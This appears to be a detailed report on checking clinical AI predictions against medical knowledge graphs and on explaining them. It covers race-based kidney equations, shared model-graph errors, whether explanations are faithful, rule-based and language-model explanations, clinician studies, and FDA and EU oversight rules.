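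In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that does not use race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and then told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. According to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 people had received credit by March 2024, gaining about two years on average.

If a hospital had checked a model in 2019 against a graph containing the official equation and the waiting-list rule, the check would have supported a prediction that the Black patient did not yet qualify and contradicted a prediction that he did. Every step in the justification for supporting the first prediction would have matched official guidance, and a clinician who compared the graph with the guidelines would have found nothing to correct.

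The same equation would have affected drug safety. US prescribing information rules out metformin, a diabetes drug, when eGFR is below 30. The table compares the two equations for three men aged 55:

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.6 | 20.8 | 19.1 | Now qualifies for the waiting list |
| Black | 2.5 | 32.3 | 29.6 | Should no longer take metformin |
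| White | 3.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 | No longer qualifies for the waiting list |

With the 2009 equation, the check would have raised no objection to metformin for the second patient.

As the third patient shows, the new equation can also give wrong values. When its developers compared it with direct measurements, its estimates were typically about 4 points too low for Black patients and about 4 points too high for other patients. The old equation's estimates had been about 4 points too high for Black patients and nearly right for everyone else. The task force chose to spread the error differently because it judged the old distribution unfair.

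A graph should therefore store an eGFR with the equation that produced it, not as a plain fact about the patient. Every result in the table is also within 3 points of a cut-off, and the typical error for some patients is larger than that. For results this close, the check should suggest a more accurate test instead of giving a firm verdict.

### When the model and the graph share an error

A model trained on hospital records from before 2021 may have learned the same race adjustment. A check against the old equation would then find no conflict, because the model and the graph would be wrong in the same way.

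The check approves a wrong answer when the model and the graph make the same error, so how many it approves depends on how often their errors coincide. Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the graph also answers, and the model is wrong on 5% of them and the graph on 2%. With only two possible answers, the model and the graph always agree when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the questions, so the check approves about 10 wrong answers. If the model learned from the same sources and repeats every one of the graph's errors, both are wrong on 2%, and the check approves 200.

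| | Independent errors | Model repeats all the graph's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Graph wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Both wrong, so the check approves | 10 | 200 |
| Model wrong, check contradicts | 490 | 300 |
| Model right, check contradicts | 190 | 0 |
| Share of contradictions that are right | 72% | 100% |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 98% | 60% |

When the graph and the model share errors, the check misses 40% of the model's errors instead of 2%. It also raises no false alarms, so a hospital that judged it only by whether its warnings were correct would think it worked better.

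If the model's errors are independent of the graph's, then as the model gets more accurate, a larger share of contradictions are false alarms caused by errors in the graph. When the model is wrong on only 1% of questions, two in three contradictions are false alarms, so a reviewer should be as ready to correct the graph as to reject the prediction.

In practice the overlap will be somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to measure. Language models learn from public text that probably includes many of the guidelines and papers used to build medical graphs. If a model repeats half of the graph's errors, both are wrong on 1% of questions.

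A model can also repeat the graph's errors if developers let it consult the graph before it answers. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false medical documents, using 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to a health question. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of questions correctly without a document, 97.5% with a correct document and 64.5% with a false one. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 42.3% when it received a false document.

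The models were instructed to answer from the document, so some of these wrong answers came from following that instruction. Newer models may also be harder to mislead. But a developer who gives a model facts from a graph usually wants it to rely on them, and an instruction to do so will also make it rely on the false ones. Checking the answer against the same graph then mostly tests whether the model copied correctly. Checking against a different source reduces the problem, as long as the two sources don't draw on the same papers.

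Reviewing the contradictions can't reveal errors that the model and the graph share, because none of the 200 shared errors in the table produces a contradiction. Someone has to compare a sample of the predictions that the check supported with evidence that neither the model nor the graph relied on. For kidney function, a laboratory can provide such evidence by injecting a harmless tracer and measuring how quickly the kidneys remove it.

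## Turning the result into an explanation

The program reaches a verdict by finding a rule and the patient facts that trigger it. The rule and facts are most of what a clinician needs to judge the verdict, so the explanation mainly has to present them without leaving out anything that could change the decision.

### What a justification should contain

Suppose a model proposes metformin for a 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who has been vomiting for two days. Her estimated kidney function (eGFR) is 27, below the limit of 30 for metformin. A good justification might look like this:

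| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model proposes starting metformin |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Rule | Do not give metformin if eGFR is below 30 |
| Patient facts | eGFR 27 on 3 June 2026, from the 2021 equation |
| Source and date | US prescribing information, limit added in 2016; a pharmacist last compared the rule with the label on 12 January 2026 |
| Not checked | Whether the low result is temporary. Her eGFR was 48 in March, and there is no later result |

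A bad explanation might read: "The AI found that metformin may be unsuitable because of this patient's age and poor kidney function, in line with current guidelines." The rule does not depend on age. "Poor" doesn't show that her kidney result is only three points below the limit, and "current guidelines" is too vague to look up. The sentence also credits the warning to the AI, which had proposed the drug. Worst of all, it gives the doctor no reason to repeat the blood test after the patient stops vomiting, when the result may be back above 30.

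The "not checked" row should list only what might change this verdict, such as a missing fact that an exception depends on, because a list of everything unchecked would be endless. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) describes a diagnostic program that similarly lists, for each disease, the important findings missing from the patient's record. The program also calculates how much of the relevant evidence is available, but the list is more useful to a doctor because two patients with the same figure may be missing different tests.

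*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (Bertl and Sinno, 2026) proposes that the explanation also include the uncertainty of each link in the reasoning and any opposing evidence, and that an expert decide cases where the evidence conflicts.

### Reasons the model never used

When the check supports a prediction, readers can mistake the graph's justification for the model's own reasoning. This is unlikely with the metformin warning, because it conflicts with the model's prediction. Suppose instead that a model labels an X-ray "pleural effusion", and the radiologist's report mentions an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm. The graph's rule derives an effusion from those two signs, but the model may have learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors had already inserted to remove the fluid. Even though the justification is sound and the prediction is right, the model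 may miss the effusion in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet.

A model explanation would have to mention the drain. Such an explanation can be accurate and still be a bad basis for treatment, as is one that cites the weight on asthma in the pneumonia model.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the prediction. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give complete and correct reasoning that did not cause its answer, so faithfulness needs a separate test.

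A path through the graph is particularly easy to mistake for the model's reasoning, and there is nearly always a path to find. Hetionet, a biomedical graph from 2017, has about 47,000 items and 2.25 million links, an average of about 96 links per item. If every item had 96 links, there would be 96 × 96 × 96, or roughly 885,000, three-step routes from any starting point, far more than the number of items. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 11 of the 66 possible pairings of item types in Hetionet have direct links, but that three steps are enough to connect all 66.

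*DrugAgent* (2024) measured this for individual drugs and proteins. Every pair in one of its two test sets was connected within five steps, as were 99.0% of the pairs in the other. Such test sets normally include drugs that don't act on the paired protein, so a path would have been available to "explain" almost any wrong prediction too.

A better test is whether two items have more paths between them than chance would produce. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* looks for types of path that occur more often than expected from the items' numbers of links. One way to find the chance level is to shuffle the graph's links many times while keeping each item's number of links the same. This becomes very slow for paths of four or five steps, so *HetNetEX* (Ghosh, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance level directly from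 the numbers of links. A drug and disease with unusually many paths between them are more likely to be related, but the result doesn't show how a separate model reached its prediction.

### Removing the cited fact

To find out whether a model used a fact, a tester can remove it from the input and run the model again. For the X-ray, the results might be:

| Image given to the model | Predicted probability of effusion |
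|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.91 |
| Diaphragm edited to look normal | 0.89 |
| Chest drain edited out | 0.24 |

These invented figures would show that the model relied on the drain and hardly at all on the diaphragm. But the justification doesn't mention the drain, so the tester has to think of testing it.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a test of this kind on six language models with 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered each question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. The share was lower when the original answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and generate the reasons afterwards.

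Random variation in the models' answers is a simpler explanation for part of this. When the researchers asked the same question ten times without deleting anything, the models gave inconsistent answers about 12% of the time on average. If the deletion test allowed the same randomness, many of the changed answers had nothing to do with the deleted concept. Answers probably vary most on questions the models get wrong, which would raise the score for wrong answers without making their explanations more faithful.

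A related problem appears in one of the worked examples, where GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function in a case about a newborn. The researchers counted both as real causes of its answer because the answer changed when they deleted them. But their summary of the case contains neither term. It describes a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, from which the model had to infer the syndrome. If the full question doesn't name the two terms either, the researchers could not have deleted them. A fair test would also repeat the unchanged question several times to measure how often the answer changes anyway, and count only changes beyond that rate.

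The test can also make it look as if a model didn't use a fact when it did. Das's program sorted 4,569 patients into those with and without influenza. Removing the results of PCR, a laboratory test for the virus, left the F1 score unchanged at 0.842, but removing the rapid antigen results as well cut it to 0.555. The antigen results had made up for the missing PCR results. Several findings often point to the same diagnosis, so a tester should remove related facts together as well as one at a time.

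Checking the predicted probability also helps, if the model gives one. A drop from 0.91 to 0.60 shows that a fact mattered even though the label stays the same.

### Rules that make the prediction

The need for such tests is smaller if the rules produce the prediction themselves. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, built models of this kind, called logical neural networks, to predict diabetes. The researchers wrote the rules, and training set the thresholds and the weight of each condition. Their version of "x and y" is:

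x and y = β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here x and y measure how far each condition holds, and training determines β and the weights w₁ and w₂. If β, w₁ and w₂ are all 1, x is 0.9 and y is 0.8, the result is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Raising w₂ to 2 lowers the result to 0.5, because it doubles the penalty for the shortfall in y from 0.2 to 0.4.

Lu and colleagues tried five sets of rules on data from 768 Pima women, a Native American group with a high rate of diabetes. The best set can diagnose diabetes either from family history combined with age or from a combination of glucose, insulin, body mass index and three other measurements. It was right for 80.5% of the test patients and had an AUC of 0.846. A set that required family history, insulin and age all to be high found only 2 of the 55 women with diabetes.

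The paper reports that the best conventional model, a random forest, was right for 77.0% of the women. However, the two kinds of model seem to have been tested on different groups. The logical networks' scores fit a test group of 154 women, but no whole number of women out of 154 gives the random forest's 76.95%, which does match 591 out of all 768. With only 154 women, the true accuracy of the best logical network could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 87%. The results suggest that a readable model can be about as accurate as the others on this small problem, but not that it is better.

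The rules are also harder to read than they look. In the set whose positive predictions were most often right (88%), the learned conditions are:

- glucose above 57.8, insulin above 395.6, BMI above 20.5 and more than 3.45 pregnancies, **or**
- a family-history score above 0.60 and insulin above 427.6.

Half of the women had a recorded insulin level of 30.5 or less, so few can have met either condition. The model still labelled 33 of the 154 test patients diabetic because it multiplies each measurement by a number that rises smoothly as the measurement passes the threshold, instead of treating the threshold as a cut-off. If it first divides glucose by the highest value in the data, 199, a woman at the threshold gets 0.15 for that condition, one at the median of 117 gets 0.34, and one at 199 gets 0.67.

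Lu and colleagues interpret the low glucose thresholds as a sign that even modest rises in glucose matter, but 57.8 mg/dL is a low blood sugar level. The dataset also apparently stores missing measurements as zeros, since the lowest recorded glucose, blood pressure and BMI are all zero, which is impossible in a living patient. These zeros may have distorted the thresholds.

A logical neural network's explanation can therefore be completely faithful, but only if it includes the whole calculation, with every weight. A simplified version such as "high glucose and high insulin" can mislead a doctor about what the model did. The explanation also applies only to the network itself. If a hospital runs a logical neural network alongside a model it has bought, it gets a second prediction but no explanation of the first model's answer.

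Das's program records each step from a patient's findings to a score for each disease, but this record doesn't fully explain the final label. The program decides who counts as positive by splitting all the patients in a dataset into two clusters, so a patient's label can depend on who else is in the dataset as well as on that patient's own findings.

### A language model that writes the explanation

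*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opaque models and adds an explanation. It predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The researchers started with 18 items of patient data, such as age, urine output and blood pressure, then added 32 numbers summarising where a patient's diagnoses sit in SNOMED CT's hierarchy, along with counts of the broad categories those diagnoses fall into.

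Adding SNOMED CT improved all four kinds of model tested, raising their AUCs from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The AUC of the best model, XGBoost, rose from 0.73 to 0.77, but the share of deaths it caught at its chosen threshold fell from 20% to 18%. If the SNOMED CT codes came from billing diagnoses, which hospitals assign after discharge, part of the improvement may come from complications that nobody could have known about on the first day.

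NEURON explains a prediction using SHAP, a method that divides the prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP estimates how much each input changes the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. The SHAP values are a model explanation, so for the pneumonia model they would have shown asthma lowering the risk.

An ordinary program lists the most influential inputs and the patient's value for each. A language model then uses this list, SNOMED CT entries, a set of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes to write a summary. In the published example, the summary attributes the patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys.

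The researchers compared these summaries with a plain text version of the SHAP values. Another language model, gpt-oss:20b, gave the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Quality | SHAP as text | NEURON's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

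A language model judged that the summaries read better, but almost none of the improvement is in faithfulness, and no clinician has rated them yet. The scores are averages over 30 runs, but every run used the same patient's data, so they seem to describe 30 explanations of one case. How NEURON would do on other patients is unknown.

The summary also can't explain the part of the model that SNOMED CT improved. The 32 numbers have no individual medical meaning, so NEURON combines them into a single item in the list of influences. If they determine a prediction, the reader learns only that something about the patient's diagnoses mattered.

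In NEURON, the list made by the ordinary program gives a reasonable account of which inputs moved the estimate. The summary mixes those inputs with the notes and general medical knowledge, and the language model is told not to mention SHAP or the model's internal workings. A doctor who reads only the summary therefore can't tell whether low oxygen changed the estimate or only appeared in the notes. Putting "what moved the estimate" and "what else is known about this patient" under separate headings would fix this.

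### Paths from a drug to a disease

Path-based explanations are common in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, trained a program called REx to walk through a graph from a drug to a disease. It earns a reward only if it arrives, and the reward is larger if the items on the way are specific. The measure of how specific an item is comes from its number of links:

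information content = −log(links of the item ÷ links in the whole graph)

In a graph with 2.25 million links, an item with 10,000 links scores 5.4 and one with 10 links scores 12.3, using natural logarithms. This steers the program away from paths like "the drug treats cancer, and this disease is a cancer", which are true but uninformative.

Nunes and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean that a path reaches the disease, not that it is faithful to a model. If REx makes the prediction itself, the path at least shows the steps it took, although a neural network chose each one. Nunes and colleagues also suggest using REx on predictions from other methods. The path is then purely a justification, and REx would search for one in the same way even if the other method had picked the drug at random.

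REx finds an average of 12 relevant paths for each proposed use of a drug in Hetionet, so someone has to decide which ones to show. Two life-science graduates rated ten of its explanations and preferred them to those of an older program, but the test was too small to show that the explanations are medically sound.

One published example explains why vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, might treat blood cancers. The path has three links: vincristine treats cancers of the lymphatic system, those cancers are associated with a gene called TIA1, and TIA1 is also associated with blood cancers. Vincristine does treat some blood cancers, but it works by stopping cells from dividing, and no link in the path shows that it acts on TIA1. The path shows that the two groups of diseases share an associated gene, which is a reason to try the drug but doesn't explain how it works.

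Bertl and Sinno argue that a path can influence a prediction without being a pharmacological mechanism. They imagine a model that scores well on standard tests and proposes a drug because the drug and the disease are densely connected in the graph. But the drug's target is absent from the diseased tissue, the drug would push the disease process in the wrong direction, and a known side effect would worsen a main symptom. A faithful explanation would show the path the model used, and a pharmacologist who read it would reject the drug.

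They think a prediction can be useful without a mechanism to explain it. A deep-learning model found the antibiotic halicin with little explanation of how it might work, and experiments on bacteria and mice then showed that it worked. They argue that a hospital or company should demand more explanation as the consequences of being wrong become more serious.

Comparing a path with a mechanism that experts have written down tests whether the path makes medical sense. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) made this comparison for 15 drug-disease pairs. On average, the program's paths shared 61.5% of their intermediate steps with the experts' versions, and about a quarter of the paths were shorter than the experts'. A shorter path may leave out the step that explains how the drug works. A high score on this test would not show whether a separate prediction model had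 used the path.

### Rewriting a trace as prose

A list of rules and values is dull to read, so developers often have a language model turn it into a paragraph. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models by having them rewrite SHAP results for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The models nearly always copied the values correctly but were less reliable about whether a feature had counted for or against the person. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got this right 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini got it right 71.2% of the time.

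In 86% of the mistakes, the language model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, one to five years' work experience had counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. Some models' explanations for students with no failed classes also referred to past struggles.

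Such mistakes are hard to spot because they sound sensible. They are most likely when the original result is surprising, which is when a doctor most needs to see it. A language model that makes such mistakes could easily have turned "asthma lowers the estimated risk" into "asthma raises the risk". The doctors would then have agreed with the sentence, and the fault in the pneumonia model would have stayed hidden.

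Van den Bulck and colleagues didn't test medical rules, but turning a rule trace into prose can also lose details. "Advise against" can become "must not receive", an exception can disappear, and a writer aiming for a smooth paragraph may drop the source's date or the list of what the program didn't check. In the metformin example, omitting just the March result would turn a reason to repeat a blood test into a reason to rule out the drug.

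A second program can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one that extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the finished text, compares them with the original SHAP table and sends any mistakes back for correction. This works for facts in the table, but it would not catch an added remark such as "probably due to fluid in the lungs", because the table has nothing to compare it with. The extraction can also go wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked a similar step by hand and found it fully correct for 94 of 100 texts.

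Das proposes a stricter method for medical reports, in which a program rejects any sentence that the trace doesn't support and uses fixed wording instead. Nobody has tested it with a language model yet. For a short warning, a hospital can use fixed wording from the start. An ordinary program can insert the drug, eGFR, limit and dates into a pharmacist-approved sentence the same way every time. If the hospital wants a longer summary from a language model, the original table should stay on the same screen.

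## How clinicians use the explanations

Besides helping clinicians decide whether to accept a prediction, a justification can help them find and report gaps in the knowledge graph. Suppose the doctor in the metformin example repeats the blood test once the woman has stopped vomiting, and her eGFR is now 38. That is above the rule's limit of 30, so the check no longer finds a conflict. But US prescribing information also advises against starting metformin when eGFR is between 30 and 45. Because the first warning quoted its rule in full, a pharmacist can see that the graph includes the ban but not the milder advice.

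### What a clinician can do with a justification

To decide whether to accept a prediction, the doctor has to judge whether the facts in the justification are right and whether the rule fits this patient. Judging these two things is usually quicker than reviewing the whole case.

A justification can also expose a mistake in the record. If the warning about amoxicillin cites a penicillin "allergy" that was really an upset stomach, the doctor can override the warning, but the next doctor will get it again. Correcting the allergy entry prevents this, but it is riskier than overriding the warning, because deleting a record of a real allergy is far worse than leaving a false one in place. The warning should therefore link to the original entry and show who made it and when.

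Doctors sometimes have a good reason to depart from a protocol. An oncologist who gives nivolumab despite the EGFR rule can note which earlier treatments failed. A colleague learns much more from that note than from "clinical judgement" picked from a menu. The curators, who maintain the rules, can also look for patterns in the notes. If 17 of the 20 overrides of a rule in one year mention the same earlier treatments, the rule probably lacks an exception, or the program can't find those treatments in the record. Doctors may share a bad habit, though, so the curators should compare the reasons with current guidance before they change anything.

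To report a bad rule, a clinician needs its identifier, the patient facts that triggered it and the evidence against it. The software can fill in the first two, which matters because few doctors will copy out an identifier during a clinic. A hospital can correct its own rules quickly, but if the error is in a shared vocabulary, such as the link that classified septic shock as a soft-tissue infection, it has to request a correction from the vocabulary's editors and switch off the affected local rules until the correction is made.

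A clinician can do all of this without knowing what caused the model's prediction. That knowledge matters more for deciding how far to rely on the model with the next patient.

### Liking, trusting, following and deciding correctly

Studies of explanations measure at least four outcomes: whether clinicians like the explanation, say they trust the system, follow its advice, and make correct decisions. Researchers often treat an improvement in one as evidence for the others.

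An invented example shows how they can come apart. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Doctors see either the answer alone or the answer with a persuasive explanation:

| | Answer alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All advice followed | 72 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 74 |

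Doctors follow the advice much more often with the explanation but make slightly fewer correct decisions. A study that used only the 80 questions with correct advice would have found that the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 90%. Researchers need to include wrong advice to tell whether an explanation improves doctors' judgement or only makes them follow advice more often.

Many studies only collect clinicians' opinions of the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated written explanations of a program's heart-rhythm predictions. Eleven agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists made no diagnoses for the researchers to score, so the survey can't show whether their trust was deserved.

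People can also like an explanation without understanding it. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported charts of each input's SHAP value. Many said the charts matched their clinical experience, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Some staff also wanted normal ranges beside the values. A rule-based justification already does something similar by showing the patient's result next to the rule's limit.

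The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1 in experiments with medical students and members of the public. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But only the text version of Occlusion-1 beat the SHAP chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text. A hospital that compares a written rule from a knowledge graph with a SHAP chart could wrongly credit the knowledge graph for clinicians' preference for text.

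### Experiments with correct advice

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the advice was correct in every case. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice could impair performance.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* has the same limit. Some physicians saw the advice explained with marks on the X-ray, and others saw it without the marks. Physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited considerably from correct advice with an explanation. This group gains the most from good advice, but it may also be the least able to spot a mistake, so bad advice could harm its work the most. The experiment couldn't test this.

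An experiment with brain scans separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans in three steps:

| Help available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| The model's prediction | 87.7% |
| The prediction and a map of influential areas of the image | 88.5% |

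The prediction clearly improved the surgeons' readings, but the further gain from the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan at each step, the prediction added about 45 correct readings out of 875, and the map added seven. The surgeons always saw the map last, so even that small gain may have come from looking at the scan again. These figures are also averages over all the scans, so they don't show how the map affected readings when the model was wrong.

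The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they reviewed, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians. Another measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 participants who were not medical experts. So even some of the best studies don't show whether explanations help doctors make better decisions.

### When the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment with wrong advice, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to decide from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients with acute breathing problems had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also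 saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with the heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the heat maps. The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A clinician could in principle have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but it seems most did not.

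This result concerns heat maps, which leave the viewer to work out why an area mattered. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) tested four other kinds of explanation with 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. Each doctor made a prescribing decision before and after seeing a recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The doctors paid more attention to recommendations when they were unsafe, but not noticeably more attention to the explanations. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was also didn't match how much they had looked at it. The study is small, but it is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires.

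Explanations can make some clinicians' decisions worse even when they help on average. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average.

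Explanations in words have had better results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's explanations affect physicians' diagnoses in radiology, using 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 12% compared with no help and by about 7% compared with seeing the model's diagnosis alone. A list of possible diagnoses helped less. Written reasoning gives a physician separate statements to compare with the image, which may be why it helped. It could help in this way even if the statements did not cause the model's answer, which is encouraging for justifications from a graph. But we can't tell from the overall gain how often physicians accepted a wrong diagnosis because the reasoning was fluent.

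More recent work on skin disease suggests that the effect depends on the reader. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and lay people, and warns that an explanation can persuade merely by being present. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint, describes two similar experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

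Given that last result, designers could have doctors enter their own diagnosis before the software shows the prediction and the verdict. This would take time, so it makes more sense for a difficult diagnosis than for a routine prescription.

### Justifications from a graph

No published experiment appears to have given clinicians graph-based justifications for wrong predictions and then scored their decisions. The closest is a small test in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Clinicians chose an insulin dose without help, then with the model's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases the researchers shuffled the explanation so that each patient feature was shown with a different feature's influence. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible case, and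 the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that anything was wrong.

Shuffling the explanations is a good way to test whether clinicians read them or only feel reassured by them. But the outcome combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, which are worth measuring separately. The shuffled explanations also gave nonsensical reasons for the model's usual dose, so the test doesn't show how clinicians respond to sensible reasons for a wrong prediction, which a graph can attach.

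A rule may be easier to challenge than a heat map because it is a definite claim. If the screen shows "septic shock is a soft-tissue infection, so cefalexin tablets are suitable", almost any doctor will reject it. The race-based kidney equation would have been harder to reject in 2019 because it was official guidance, and a careful reader who looked it up would have become more confident in the wrong answer. A justification probably protects clinicians only if they would recognise its false step.

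An experiment on these explanations should include wrong predictions that the check supports as well as ones it contradicts, because errors are harder to notice when the check supports them.

### The exemption in US law

Whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation also affects how the law treats the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria:

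1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

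FDA explains its reading of these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and made a minor correction to one issued on 6 January. Its examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, include several close to the cases in this report:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warns of a drug allergy, using current drug labels and the patient's record | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
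| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after a clinician enters the result of an authorised EGFR test | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Detects abnormalities in a medical image | Device |
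| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |

No explanation can bring image analysis or the sepsis alarm within the exemption. Image analysis fails the first criterion, and the sepsis alarm fails the fourth because FDA assumes that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the reasons. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA used to treat urgency as part of the third criterion, and moving it to the fourth changed little in practice. FDA still hasn't defined how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical".

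The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to miss something because no program flagged it. A check can cause the second kind of error when it gives no warning. A doctor who is used to allergy warnings may stop asking patients about allergies, and then prescribe amoxicillin to someone whose allergy was never recorded.

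### Whether a rule trace meets the fourth criterion

A doctor can probably review the basis for the check's own warning. If the software advises against amoxicillin because of a rule and an allergy entry, the doctor can review both. FDA also recommends that the output report missing or unexpected data, as the "not checked" row in the metformin example would. The developer would still have to describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and how the software was developed and tested.

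One of FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA says the program fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't tell which information from the record it considers, doesn't have enough detail about the development and validation data, and gets no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

If the developer adds a check that finds a guideline supporting the suggested follow-up, the clinician can see a good medical argument for it but still doesn't know which variables influenced the model's suggestion. FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline. Here the check did the matching after the model had made its suggestion, so a rule trace alone probably wouldn't be enough for FDA.

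A trace that appears only when the check supports the model gives the doctor nothing to review in other cases. It would be safer to provide the trace with a model explanation, the inputs and the test results, under separate headings. A developer could argue that the "basis" for a recommendation is its medical justification, regardless of how the program produced it. That reading isn't unreasonable, since a doctor who can verify the justification doesn't need to rely on the model. FDA's guidance is also nonbinding and allows other approaches that let the professional review the basis.

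Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be legal. It counts as a device, so the developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which may include a review before sale.

### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has no similar test based on reviewing the reasons. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under *Article 13*, the system's instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, how it can provide information that helps explain its output.

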